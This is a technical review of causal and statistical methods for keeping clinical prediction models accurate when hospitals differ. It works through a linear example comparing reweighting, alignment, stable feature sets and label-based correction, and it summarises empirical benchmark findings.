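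Methods that learn a graph from data also assume faithfulness, meaning that the only independences in the data are those the graph implies. Sensible medical care can violate this assumption. Suppose that severe patients are 10 percentage points more likely to die than mild ones who receive the same treatment, and that intensive treatment lowers every patient's risk by 20 points. If a hospital gives intensive treatment to 80% of severe patients and 30% of mild ones, the two effects cancel and severity looks unrelated to death. An algorithm would then delete the arrow from severity to death. At a hospital that treats both groups alike, the death rate would still be 10 points higher among severe patients.

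Labelled target records, or records from a second source with a different treatment policy, would expose this coincidence, but unlabelled target records would not, because they do not include deaths. Common sense may also reveal the error. Severity and death are independent overall here but associated among patients who received the same treatment, so the algorithm would identify treatment as a common effect of both, which is impossible because death cannot influence earlier treatment. A developer who already knows the graph does not need to assume faithfulness. Kostin and colleagues note that separation in the graph is enough to guarantee a stable prediction, and that faithfulness is needed only to infer the graph from the data.

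### Meaning, coverage and the choice of sites

The inputs and the outcome have to mean the same thing at every site. In the dermatology data, clinicians usually recorded a patient's sex in the United States, whereas patients in Colombia reported their own. Butler and colleagues describe a model trained on measured body mass index that then receives self-reported values. They also cite the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which a more sensitive diagnostic tool moves cancer patients to a later stage although their health has not changed. Those patients are typically sicker than the rest of their old stage and healthier than the rest of their new one, so average survival improves in both.

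Unlabelled records might show that body mass index is lower at the target, but not whether the patients are slimmer or understate their weight. Labelled records would show that body mass index relates differently to the outcome there, but they wouldn't explain why. The most direct check is to weigh some of the patients who reported their weight.

The source data must also cover the target's range, at least for the inputs the model uses. Singh and colleagues followed common exclusion criteria for intensive care research and left out patients admitted for burns, so their data would be a poor basis for predictions in a burns unit. Unlabelled target records can reveal such a gap, so coverage is the easiest of these assumptions to check when there are few inputs. With dozens of inputs, almost every patient has a combination of values the source lacks, and someone has to judge which differences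 matter.

Methods that compare sites assume that the training sites differ in the ways the target will. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) describes hypothetical X-ray data from hospitals that use different equipment but the same imaging protocols. A method that compares these hospitals may find features unaffected by equipment, but developers would not know that the resulting model could fail at a hospital that takes more of its X-rays from front to back.

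Kostin and colleagues construct a linear example in which finding a true cause does not help. X1 and X2 cause Y, which causes X3 and X4. The two sources differ only in X1, so each of the eight sets that contain X1 has a stable relation to Y across the sources. Invariant causal prediction returns the only variable these sets share, X1. At the target, however, X2 and X3 shift as well. If each shifts by t, the model with only X1 has a mean squared error of 2 + t², because it ignores the change in X2. Of the eight sets, only {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4} are stable at this target. Unlabelled target data would show that X2 had shifted, but choosing between X3 and X4 requires knowing which of their mechanisms has changed.

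### Why source data cannot settle the question

Kostin and colleagues state that no amount of source data alone can determine whether a feature set is stable for a given target. Suppose that at each of twenty source hospitals 20% of patients have a disease, and that a test is positive in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. A patient who tests positive then has a 67% chance of having the disease at every source hospital. One possible target hospital uses the same test, so the chance there is also 67%. Another uses a new kit that is positive in 30% of healthy patients instead of 10%, which lowers the chance to 40%. The source records are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to determine which kind of hospital the model will be used in.

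The twenty hospitals still provide some evidence if the target is a random draw from the same population of hospitals. Each of the 21 would then be equally likely to be the one that differs from the rest, so the chance that the first twenty agree and the target differs is at most 1 in 21. But random sampling is again an assumption about the target, and it would fail if the target hospital wanted a new model because it had just replaced its laboratory equipment.

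One response to this uncertainty is to look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error over every causal model consistent with the training sites, as *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) does. In the paper's linear setting, the ranking of methods changes drastically when the training sites do not determine which relations are stable. A method that performs best when the sites determine these relations may therefore be a poor choice when they do not.

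### Reweighting and alignment need the same trust

Reweighting by inputs requires no graph, but it assumes covariate shift, which means that the full set of inputs the hospital recorded is a stable feature set. Causal methods instead assume that a chosen subset is stable. Unlabelled data cannot confirm either assumption, because both concern P(Y | inputs) at the target.

The label shift assumption is slightly easier to refute. If the prevalence estimated from the share of target patients the classifier flags is well below 0% or above 100%, something other than prevalence must have changed. But a plausible estimate does not show that the assumption is true.

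Alignment assumes that P(Y|Z) is the same in the source and target once the distributions of the features Z match. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) argues that requiring identical feature distributions is often far too strict, and proposes instead measuring how well the source's features cover the target's. Coverage is easier to achieve than a perfect match, but it does not help if the same features imply different risks at the two sites.

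Choosing between these methods also involves causal assumptions. Richens and Everitt show that a method can adapt to both covariate shift and label shift only if it has information about whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Source data on X and Y generally cannot provide this information, so they describe the task as containing a hidden causal discovery problem. Unlabelled target data can help in principle, because if we know that an outside influence has changed Y, a change in P(X) suggests that Y causes X.

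| Method | What must be the same at the target | What unlabelled target data can refute | What experts have to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by inputs | Risk given all the inputs | That the source covers the target | Patients with the same records run the same risk |
| Reweighting by outcome | Inputs given the outcome | That some prevalence could explain the target's inputs | The disease looks the same at both sites |
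| Alignment | Risk given the learned features | That the features match | Matching features imply matching risks |
| Causal, from a graph | Mechanisms outside the shift set | That certain input mechanisms are unchanged | The graph and the shift set |
| Causal, from several sites | Risk given the chosen inputs | That the inputs shift only as they do among the sources | The sources differ in the ways the target will |

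Labelled target data could refute any claim in the second column. In the test-kit example, 50 patients with positive results would be enough to distinguish a risk of 67% from one of 40%, because the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. Recalibration and fine-tuning use such labels directly, so they depend less on assumptions about what stays the same. Measuring how far the inputs have shifted is a poor substitute for labels. Singh and colleagues found only a low correlation between the size of the shift between hospitals and the loss of performance.

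Without labels, the choice of method depends on which assumptions someone can defend. A laboratory manager knows whether the test kit has changed, and a clinician may know whether doctors at the new hospital order tests for the same reasons. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the features inside a neural network. Causal methods therefore have an advantage where experts understand the process well. Where they do not, nobody can support many of the claims in a detailed causal graph, and a developer may find it easier to argue that the new hospital resembles the old ones.

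### Working with a wrong or partial graph

Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often misspecified or incomplete. A missing arrow is the more serious error because it can make an unstable set look stable. An unnecessary arrow can only open paths, so it may make the model exclude useful inputs but cannot hide instability. It is therefore safer to include an arrow when in doubt, although a graph with every possible arrow leaves no stable set.

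A sensitivity check shows whether a disagreement about the graph affects the choice of inputs. In the lung cancer example, an unrecorded occupational hazard makes smoking an unstable input only if smoking rates also differ between sites. If experts disagree about the hazard, the developer should therefore check whether smoking rates differ before trying to resolve the dispute.

Causal discovery algorithms can propose graphs, but they rarely identify a single one. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and independence tests cannot distinguish between them at any sample size. Fast Causal Inference, a widely used algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, uses independence tests to determine which variables to connect. It then directs an arrow only where the arrow has the same direction in every graph in the class, and leaves the other arrowheads open.

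Singh and colleagues applied this algorithm to intensive care data, including the hospital as one of the variables. The hospital directly affected age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six laboratory measurements. It affected the remaining vital signs and measurements only through other variables. This result shortens the list of mechanisms experts have to examine. The researchers treat their graph as a compact summary of independences and do not use it to infer treatment effects.

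Subbaswamy and Saria base predictions on a partial graph. They pool the source data, add the site as a variable that no other variable can cause, and run a version of the same algorithm. The variables that may depend directly on the site form a suggested shift set, which the developer can edit. The method searches for predictions that are stable in every graph of the equivalence class and chooses the one with the lowest error on held-out source data. The chosen prediction is therefore stable whichever of these graphs is right, but it may not be if faithfulness is violated or the shift set is incomplete.

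Requiring stability in every candidate graph can leave few useful inputs. If some labelled target data are available, Kostin and colleagues instead keep the largest stable sets of inputs for each candidate graph and each possible shift set. If the true graph and shift set are among the candidates, the collection contains a set that predicts at least as well as any stable set, and the target labels help find a good model.

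In the linear example, a model using the stable set of X1, X2 and X4 has an error of 0.5 for any shift, while a model with all four inputs has an error of 1/3 + t²/9. The stable set is better by 0.83 at t = 3, and the full model is better by 0.06 at t = 1. The number of labels needed to find the better model is roughly proportional to the reciprocal of the difference in error, so it takes about 15 times as many labels at t = 1 as at t = 3, though choosing the wrong model also matters much less at t = 1.

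### Does good adaptation require causal knowledge?

Butler and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt for the bolder claim that a model needs causal reasoning to generalise under a large enough set of shifts. Richens and Everitt study an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. In a prediction task, the decision is the predicted outcome and the utility is the negative of the loss. The shifts are "local interventions", which change a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as adding five to every heart rate or making everyone a smoker. A shift can also be a mixture that applies one rule with some probability and another rule otherwise. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret is the best possible expected utility after the shift minus the expected utility it achieves.

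They prove that an agent with zero regret under all such mixtures must have learned the true causal model. More precisely, its decisions determine the graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility, directly or indirectly. If the regret is small but not zero, the agent's decisions determine an approximate model. This model may lack weak arrows, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with the correct causal model, including all common causes, can find the best decision after any shift.

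The proof relies on finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a treatment gains 3 points if a patient has a disease and loses 1 point otherwise, so treating is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 25%. A questioner tells the agent only that someone made the patient smoke with probability q and otherwise removed the disease. The probability of disease is then q × P(disease | do(smoking)). If an agent with no regret starts treating at q = 0.5, then P(disease | do(smoking)) must be 0.25/0.5 = 50%. Similar questions about other variables reveal the rest of the model.

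The theorem holds for almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on how the variables are distributed and the decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility. A treatment decision usually does affect those variables. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the theorem to such cases in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

The theorem applies to any agent with low enough regret, however it was trained, and the agent's causal knowledge can be implicit. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes this knowledge as a model that one can reconstruct by querying the agent. If pooled training produced a network with low regret under all these shifts, that network would contain the causal model too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a method with an explicit graph will predict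 better.

The theorem also requires robustness to interventions on every relevant variable, including unrecorded ones, but a hospital model may face only a few kinds of shift. If only the age mix differs between hospitals, training a flexible model on pooled data can be enough. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have less complete causal knowledge, and accept that other assumptions built into learning algorithms may be enough for many real tasks.

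Stable predictors do not generally meet the theorem's condition. Surgery excludes the target's treatment policy by design, whereas an agent with no regret would take the policy into account and so would have to know it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that such theorems assume the agent knows which domain it is in, and instead studies agents that must learn what they need from experience. Richens and Everitt anticipate this objection, arguing that adapting to an unknown shift is harder, so any knowledge that a known shift requires is still necessary. They are right, but that knowledge may no longer be sufficient. A model with a perfect causal graph of sepsis would still have to infer whether the second hospital had older patients or faulty monitors.

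An explicit graph can also be wrong, and the low-regret guarantee applies only to models close to the truth. Domain generalisation methods do not consistently beat pooled training, which Jalaldoust (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, attributes partly to a mismatch between assumed structure and real-world needs.

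## The approaches compared on one worked example

The best approach depends on what has changed at the target, which is rarely known for real data. In an artificial system one can specify the change and calculate every method's error exactly. The four-input example of Kostin and colleagues from the last section is such a system:

Y = X1 + X2 + noise

X3 = Y + noise

X4 = Y + noise

X1, X2 and the three noise terms are independent of each other, each with variance 1, and every variable has mean zero in the source domain. X1 and X2 could be two risk factors, Y the severity of a disease, and X3 and X4 two blood tests that respond to it. The paper uses uniform noise, but the calculations below assume normal noise with the same variance because it leaves every linear model's error unchanged and makes the best possible prediction linear.

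The target hospital can differ in three ways, each with a shift of size t:

- **Case A, different patients.** The averages of X1 and X2 both rise by t, so average severity and both blood tests rise by 2t.
- **Case B, a new test kit.** The kit records X3 as t too high, but the patients are the same.
- **Case C, both.** The patients differ and the kit reads too high.

The table gives the mean squared error at the target when data are unlimited.

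| Method | A: different patients | B: new test kit | C: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, uncorrected | 1/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| All inputs, importance weighting | 1/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| Aligning the input averages | 1/3 + 4t² | 1/3 | 1/3 + 4t² |
| Direct causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest stable set | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Graph plus unlabelled target data | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

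No method can have an error below 1/3 in any of these cases. Kostin and colleagues derive the case C errors for predictors that use all inputs, the direct causes or the largest stable set. The entries for weighting, alignment and correction with unlabelled data are new calculations for this comparison.

### Where the errors come from

The source model has three estimates of severity, Y: X1 + X2, X3 and X4. Each differs from Y by independent noise with a variance of 1, so the best prediction is their average, (X1 + X2 + X3 + X4)/3, which has a mean squared error of 1/3. If only the patients differ, all three estimates rise by 2t along with Y, and the error does not change. The new kit makes one estimate too high by t, which raises the average by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the mean squared error.

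Importance weighting leads to the same model, because the model is well specified. That model needs no correction in case A but does in case B, where weighting does not change the old kit's X3 readings.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size. When the means of normally distributed inputs shift, the logarithm of the mean squared weight is the sum of the squared shifts, each divided by a variance. X1 and X2 contribute t² each. The kit's offset contributes t²/1.5, because X3 has a variance of 1.5 once the other three inputs are known. The mean squared weight is exp(2t²) in case A, exp(2t²/3) in case B and exp(8t²/3) in case C. Dividing 1,000 source patients by these values gives effective sizes of 135, 513 and 69 at t = 1. At t = 2, the effective size is 69 in case B and less than one in the other two cases. With the paper's uniform noise, some weights would not exist. In case A with t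 = 1, for example, 29% of target patients would have a value of X1 that never occurs at the source.

Weighting would help if the model left out X2, perhaps because X2 is too expensive to measure routinely. In case A, a source model that uses only X1 has an error of 2 + t², because it does not account for the rise in X2. If the developer has X2 for a sample of patients at each hospital, weights based on both risk factors make the source patients' weighted average X2 match the target's. A regression with an intercept, fitted to the weighted data, then adds t to every prediction, which reduces the error to 2.

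Weighting by outcome is wrong even in case A, because it assumes that P(X|Y) is stable, but two of the inputs cause Y. It would estimate that average severity had risen by 2.25t instead of 2t, and add t/4 to predictions that were already correct. The error would rise from 1/3 to 1/3 + t²/16.

The alignment in the table subtracts each hospital's averages from its inputs. In case B this removes the kit's offset exactly. In the other two cases it also removes the real change in the patients. The predictions then average zero while severity averages 2t, which adds 4t² to the squared error. The same objection applies to alignment when prevalence differs. The aligned regression that Chen and Bühlmann analyse, which equalises the average prediction instead of each input, is no better in this example. Its error is 1/2 in case B, where it has to drop X3, and 7/3 + 4t² in case A.

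The direct causes predict Y with an error of 1 at any hospital where Y's mechanism is unchanged. In case A, the largest stable set, or stable blanket, contains all four inputs. In cases B and C, it excludes X3, leaving two estimates of severity to average, so the error is 1/2.

### Correcting the test with unlabelled data

The graph suggests a better option than dropping X3. Both tests respond to severity in the same way, so a change in the patients moves their averages by the same amount, while the new kit moves only the average of X3. The gap between the two averages at the target therefore reveals the offset:

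average X3 − average X4 = 0 in case A, and t in cases B and C

Subtracting this gap from every X3 reading restores the relation the source model learned, so the error is 1/3 in all three cases. The correction needs no outcomes from the target and few patients. The difference between the two tests has a variance of 2 across patients, so 200 unlabelled records are enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1. Using this estimate adds only about 0.001 to the squared error. Alignment uses the same records but removes every change in an average.

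This correction depends on knowing which test might have changed. Suppose the hospital had replaced the kit for X4 instead, and the developer wrongly blamed X3. The gap would be −t, so the developer would add t to correct X3 readings. Both tests would then be t too high, for an error of 1/3 + 4t²/9, which is worse than no correction. The developer could use the risk factors to catch this mistake. If Y's mechanism is unchanged, the average of X4 should equal the sum of the averages of X1 and X2, but here it would exceed that sum by t.

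The check does not resolve every case. If both kits read t too high, the unlabelled records look the same as if the disease had become more severe by t in patients with the same risk factors, but the correct prediction for a given patient differs by t between the two explanations.

Instead of a constant, a faulty kit might add a random error with standard deviation t to each reading. The uncorrected model would again have an error of 1/3 + t²/9, but the averages of X3 and X4 would be equal. The fault would still show in the unlabelled data, because the difference between the two tests would have a variance of 2 + t² instead of 2. A developer who noticed this could give X3 less weight. At t = 2, the best weights would reduce the error from 0.78 to 0.45, slightly below the stable set's 0.50.

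### When an unstable input is worth keeping

Without a correction, the model in case C can use all four inputs, with an error of 1/3 + t²/9, or only the stable set, with an error of 1/2. The two errors are equal when t² = 3/2, or t ≈ 1.22, and for smaller shifts it is better to keep the unstable test, X3. Dropping X3 always adds 1/6 to the error, because it leaves two estimates of severity instead of three, whereas keeping it adds t²/9. X3 has a standard deviation of 2 among source patients, so the new kit must be off by more than about 0.6 standard deviations before dropping the test reduces the error. The crossover is the same in case B, because the change in patients affects neither model.

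For a model that will be used in many hospitals, the average error depends on the average of t². Suppose one hospital in ten has a kit that reads 3 too high and the others have accurate kits. The average of t² is then 0.9, below the threshold of 1.5, so using all inputs lowers the average error from 0.50 to 0.43. But at the hospitals with the faulty kit, using all inputs gives an error of 1.33.

### What two source hospitals would show

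A developer without a causal graph might have data from two source hospitals that differ only in the average of X1. A model that leaves out X1 predicts too low at the hospital where X1 is higher and too high at the other, so invariant causal prediction rejects the eight subsets without X1 and accepts the eight with it. It then returns X1 alone, the only variable in all eight accepted subsets. X1 is a cause of Y, but predicting from it alone is unsafe because the error rises to 2 + t² at a target where X2 rises by t.

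Other methods that compare sites would use all four inputs in this example. The four together have the same relation to Y at both hospitals, so invariant risk minimisation returns the ordinary source model, as Kostin and colleagues point out. Choosing the accepted subset with the lowest source error gives the same model. Anchor regression also gives it for every value of γ, because the model's average residual is already zero at each hospital.

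The table shows how the eight accepted subsets perform in case C.

| Inputs | Error at the source | Error at the target | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 2 + t² | 3.00 | 11.00 |
| X1, X2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X1, X3 | 2/3 | 2/3 + t²/9 | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| X1, X4 | 2/3 | 2/3 + t²/9 | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| X1, X2, X3 | 1/2 | 1/2 + t²/4 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
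| X1, X3, X4 | 2/5 | 2/5 + t²/25 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| All four | 1/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

We cannot tell from the source data that adding X4 to X1 and X2 is safer than adding X3, because both resulting sets have an error of 1/2 on that data.

Between t ≈ 0.97 and t ≈ 1.58, the best of the eight is {X1, X3, X4}, which is not a stable set. The model misses part of the effect of the rise in X2, which makes its predictions too low, while the new kit makes them too high, and by luck the two errors largely cancel. If the kit had read t too low instead, the model's error would be 2/5 + 9t²/25.

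Kostin and colleagues prove that a developer cannot always rule out such subsets, even with full knowledge of the graph and the shift set. In one of their examples, Y causes every input and every input may shift. If the inputs outside some subset shift greatly and those inside it do not shift, that subset is the best choice. This could happen with any non-empty subset, so the developer cannot discard any of them before seeing the target.

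### Adding a few target labels

A small number of labelled patients from the target makes a new option available, which is to ignore the source entirely. With n labels, a regression of Y on the four inputs with an intercept has an expected error of

1/3 × (n + 1)(n − 2) / (n(n − 6))

The error is 0.73 with 10 labelled patients and just under 0.50 with 16, so this approach beats the stable set from 16 labels onwards. In case C with t = 3, 10 labels are enough to beat the uncorrected source model, whose error is 1.33. Using the source model there would be negative transfer.

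Kostin and colleagues designed their two-step procedure to benefit from the source data without this risk. It first discards candidates that differ too much from a target-only model, then repeatedly combines the rest and drops those too far from the combination (see the section on learning from several sites). The average squared difference between two models' predictions can be at most C₁(d + log(1/α))/n in the first step and C₂(log K + log(1/α))/n in the second. Here d is the number of inputs, K is the number of candidates still in use, α is the accepted probability of failure, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the second step would drop every candidate, the procedure uses the one closest to the combination.

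The guarantee concerns the excess error, which is the error above that of the best linear model for the target. With probability at least 1 − α,

excess error ≤ the smaller of C(d + log(1/α))/n and ε + Δ + 3r

The first quantity is the rate at which target-only training improves, so the procedure is worse than ignoring the source by at most a constant factor. In the second, ε is the excess error of the best candidate. Δ is the largest gap between the best candidate and any worse candidate the procedure may fail to rule out, and is zero if all the others are clearly worse. r comes from training the candidates on a limited number of source patients, and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

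The theorem also requires a minimum number of target labels. This minimum grows slightly faster than the number of inputs, but it does not depend on how small an excess error the developer wants. Target-only training needs ten times as many labels to reduce its excess error to a tenth. The procedure can therefore need far fewer target labels if one of the candidates is very good.

### Correcting a model instead of choosing one

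Another option is to use labels to adjust a single model. In the four-input example, the uncorrected model's predictions are too high by t/3 for everyone in cases B and C. Changing the intercept removes this error, and estimating the new intercept from n labelled patients gives an expected error of 1/3 + 1/(3n) in all three cases. With two labels, this equals the stable set's error of 1/2, and with three or more it is lower. This correction requires no graph, unlabelled data or list of candidates. It works this well only because the kit's error is constant. If the kit added a random error instead, a new intercept would not help.

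*When few labeled target data suffice* (Ha and Chen, 2025) develops this idea for shifts that affect more than the intercept. It shows that with d inputs and n target labels, any method that uses only target data has an excess error of at least a constant times the smaller of d/n and 1 for some targets, even with unlimited unlabelled records. With 100 inputs and 20 labels, such a method cannot guarantee much. But if the source and target differ in only r dimensions, source data can supply everything they share, and the excess error can fall to the order of r/n.

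The worked example has three inputs whose averages shift. Aligned regression gives them coefficients of about 0.17, 0.22 and 0.26, whereas the best coefficients for the target are all 0.25. The differences between the two sets of coefficients are in the ratio 7 : 3 : −1, which one can calculate from unlabelled data alone. The target labels are then needed only to estimate how far to move the coefficients in that direction, which is one number instead of three.

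The theory assumes that Y causes all the inputs, and the developer has to know what kind of shift has occurred, since each kind needs a different starting model. Ha and Chen treat three kinds: a hidden influence that is added to the inputs and the outcome, a change in how the inputs affect each other, and a change in how Y affects them. If the developer does not know which applies, their algorithm fine-tunes from several starting models and selects among the results with a small labelled validation set. The penalty for this selection grows only with the logarithm of the number of starting models. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, also combine plentiful source data with a little target data, but they treat discrete variables and use a causal graph.

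### How many labels it takes to choose

The procedure needs on the order of 1/m labels to tell a good candidate from a worse one, where m is the difference between their target errors. If the good candidate is nearly perfect, the two candidates' predictions differ by about √m for a typical patient. Averaging over n patients reduces the noise in the outcomes to the order of 1/√n, so the difference becomes detectable once √m exceeds 1/√n, that is, once n exceeds 1/m.

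To prove that no method can do fundamentally better, Kostin and colleagues construct a target with two equally common types of patient. One type has an average outcome of √m and the other an average of zero, but nobody knows which is which. The first candidate predicts √m for one type, the second predicts it for the other type, and the source data favour neither. If m is at most 3/(28n), any method has an excess error of at least m/8, with probability at least 3/8, on at least one of the two possible targets. A method that must pick one of the two candidates does worse. In a similar construction with m at most 1/(16n), its probability of picking the wrong one is at least 7/16 for one of the targets, compared with 1/2 for random guessing.

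In these bounds, the number of labels depends on the margin in the same way as in the procedure's guarantee, but the constants are too small for the bounds to be a practical guide. For a margin of 0.01, the general bound applies only to ten or fewer labels, but choosing reliably would take far more.

The 1/margin rule also holds only if the best candidate's excess error is small compared with the margin. This condition fails near the crossover in case C. At t = 1, the model with all inputs has an excess error of 0.11 and beats the stable set by only 0.06. A developer who simply compares the two models' average errors on labelled target patients needs about 370 patients at t = 1, 31 at t = 2 and 6 at t = 3 for a 95% chance of choosing the better one. That is about 60 times as many labels at t = 1 as at t = 3, whereas the 1/margin rule suggests 15 times as many. A developer with 370 labels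 would have no reason to choose either model, because target-only training would already have an error of 0.34.

Large shifts make the choice easier. For linear systems in which the shift adds something to the inputs, Kostin and colleagues prove that the errors of stable sets stay the same while those of all other sets grow in proportion to t², apart from exceptional systems in which effects cancel. As this gap widens, the number of labels needed to separate stable from unstable sets falls in proportion to 1/t² until it reaches the theorem's minimum. Candidates based on causal knowledge are most useful here, because pooled training produces large errors and a few labels are enough to reveal them.

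A larger shift does not help to choose between two stable sets, because the error of {X1, X2, X4} is 1/2 lower than that of {X1, X2} at every value of t. After a large shift, the theorem guarantees only that the procedure's error is no higher than that of the worst stable set among its candidates. This bound is 1 if {X1, X2} is a candidate. A developer who knows the graph and the shift set can exclude {X1, X2}, which lowers the bound to 1/2.

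Kostin and colleagues simulated case C with 1,000 source patients and either four or eight target labels, repeating each setting 3,000 times. They gave the procedure three lists of candidates:

- two sets, for a developer who knows the graph and the shift set (the stable set and all inputs)
- the eight sets that contain X1, for one who has only compared the two source hospitals
- all 16 sets, for one who knows nothing

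For small shifts, the three lists gave nearly the same error as using all inputs. For large shifts, all three had errors close to the stable set's 1/2, so even a developer with no causal knowledge lost little. The lists differed most for medium shifts, where the procedure could not reliably discard unstable candidates with only four labels. Its error rose above the stable set's, generally by more for longer lists. With eight labels, much of this excess error disappeared.

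### Light sensors and gene activity

Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on real measurements. Their main experiment used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarising filters and sensors, whose causal graph is known from its physics. The models had to predict one sensor's reading from other variables in the tunnel. Each of the three sources had 10,000 measurements. One source recorded the device in its normal state, and for the other two the experimenters had changed something hidden from the models, such as the angle of a filter. At the target, they changed a different setting, which caused a strong shift. The candidates were all subsets that invariant causal prediction had accepted.

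The pooled source model had the highest error on 6,000 held-out target measurements, averaged over 50 runs. Anchor regression had the next highest, followed by the model using only the inputs that all accepted subsets shared. The two-step procedure had a low error even with few labels. As the number of labels grew, it also did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target labels. This agrees with the theory, although the researchers set C₁ and C₂ by a rule of thumb that does not guarantee the theorem's conditions, and kept it because it worked best in practice. The shift was also strong, and the theory predicts the largest benefit for strong shifts.

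The task in a second test with the same device was to predict the lamp's brightness from photographs of the inside of the tunnel. The inputs were 512 features from CLIP, a pretrained image network. Subsets of these features have no obvious meaning, so the 21 candidates came instead from training with three methods on each of the seven combinations of three sources. The three methods (pooled training, invariant risk minimisation and minimising the error at the worst source) produced very similar models, all with high errors at the target. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target labels led to negative transfer, even though a target-only model was among the options. The two-step procedure avoided this, but the results are averages of only five runs.

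The gene experiment was harder for causal methods. It used the activity of ten genes in human cells, with one gene chosen at random as the outcome and the other nine as inputs. The sources were untreated cells and three groups of cells with one of the genes suppressed. Invariant causal prediction rejected every subset of the inputs, probably because many unrecorded genes influence those in the data. The researchers therefore used all 512 subsets as candidates and gave the procedure between 5 and 60 labelled cells from the target. They had chosen this target because it differed most from untreated cells.

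This experiment tests whether the procedure works with a long list of candidates. It cannot show that causal knowledge helps, because the list contained no causal knowledge. The measurements are also imprecise, because only 62 target cells were left for testing. If the errors are roughly normal, a mean squared error from that many cells has a standard error of about 18% of its value. Averaging over 20 runs reduces this uncertainty only to the extent that the runs use different test cells.

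## Results on real data

In the worked example, the model with all four inputs beat the model using only the largest stable set until the new test kit was off by about 1.2. An artificial example can have a shift of any size, so it cannot show how often real sites differ that much. In most large comparisons on real data, pooled training on all inputs has been hard to beat.

### The case for pooled training

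In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared domain generalisation methods, including invariant risk minimisation, on several image collections. None of the methods systematically beat pooled training. Later benchmarks, such as WILDS in 2021 and TableShift in 2023, collected shifts that arise in practice. Results on TableShift, a tabular benchmark, were much the same, and Kostin and colleagues still described this outcome as frequent in 2026.

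These benchmarks test algorithms, and an algorithm may fail to find stable inputs that exist. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, therefore chose causal inputs by hand and tested whether models using only those inputs transferred better. They used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from TableShift. In each task they trained models on some sites and tested them on others. They sorted the inputs after reading the relevant research and consulting a medical practitioner. The table shows their categories for predicting a diabetes diagnosis, where the sites are racial groups.

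| Category | Rule | Examples | Inputs (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex | 4 |
| Arguably causal | Causal, or may plausibly affect the outcome even if the outcome also affects it | Obesity, diet, alcohol | 17, including the 4 above |
| Anticausal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease | 6 |

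In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, both at the training sites and at new ones. Models with the arguably causal inputs fell in between. Accuracy also dropped less from old sites to new ones when models used all the inputs, although some of these differences were within the margin of error. In tasks with anticausal inputs (effects of the outcome), adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy at the new sites, whereas one would expect it to reduce accuracy if such inputs were generally unreliable.

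Special algorithms, which could be run on the eight tasks with enough training sites, did not change the main finding. Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in average loss between sites, typically did about as well as ordinary models restricted to the causal or arguably causal inputs. Causal discovery algorithms, including invariant causal prediction, either failed to run or chose inputs that predicted no better than the hand-picked ones. Moving single inputs between categories did not change the main finding either.

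The size of the advantage varied between tasks. For diabetes, the models' accuracies at the new site were within roughly one percentage point of each other, including that of a model that gives everybody the same answer. For income, they differed by up to roughly 20 points. Accuracy measures only how many yes-or-no answers are correct, so a model that always answers no is hard to beat when most people do not have the condition. Measuring how well the models rank people by risk might have shown clearer differences between them.

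Nastl and Hardt conclude that the assumptions of the theory of stable prediction are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, though they do not claim to have refuted the theory. They also conclude that advocates of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

### What the hand-picked inputs tested

These results may not count against causal methods in general. A model restricted to direct causes is the most cautious causal method, and theory recommends it only when nothing else is known to be stable. In the worked example, this model beat the one with all inputs only once the new kit was off by about 2.4. A model using the largest stable set, which added an unshifted blood test to the direct causes, did so once the kit was off by about half that much. Nastl and Hardt did not test an equivalent of that set, since choosing it requires knowing which effects of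 the outcome are stable.

Their causal inputs may also have omitted some causes. They acknowledge this risk and added the broader category because of it. In the diabetes task, the four causal inputs exclude obesity because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. If obesity is more common in one racial group than another, people with the same education, sex, marital status and smoking history will have different risks in the two groups, so the four inputs are not a stable feature set. The worked example had the same problem when a model used only one of the two risk factors and the other shifted.

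*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) supports this objection with data. It reports that several inputs labelled causal show concept shift, meaning that their relation to the outcome differs between sites, and that some non-causal inputs are stable. A model with all inputs benefits from the stable non-causal ones, so its better performance is unsurprising. On this view, the experiments show that the inputs labelled causal did not meet the assumptions of causal prediction, and they give little evidence about how well a model would transfer if its inputs did.

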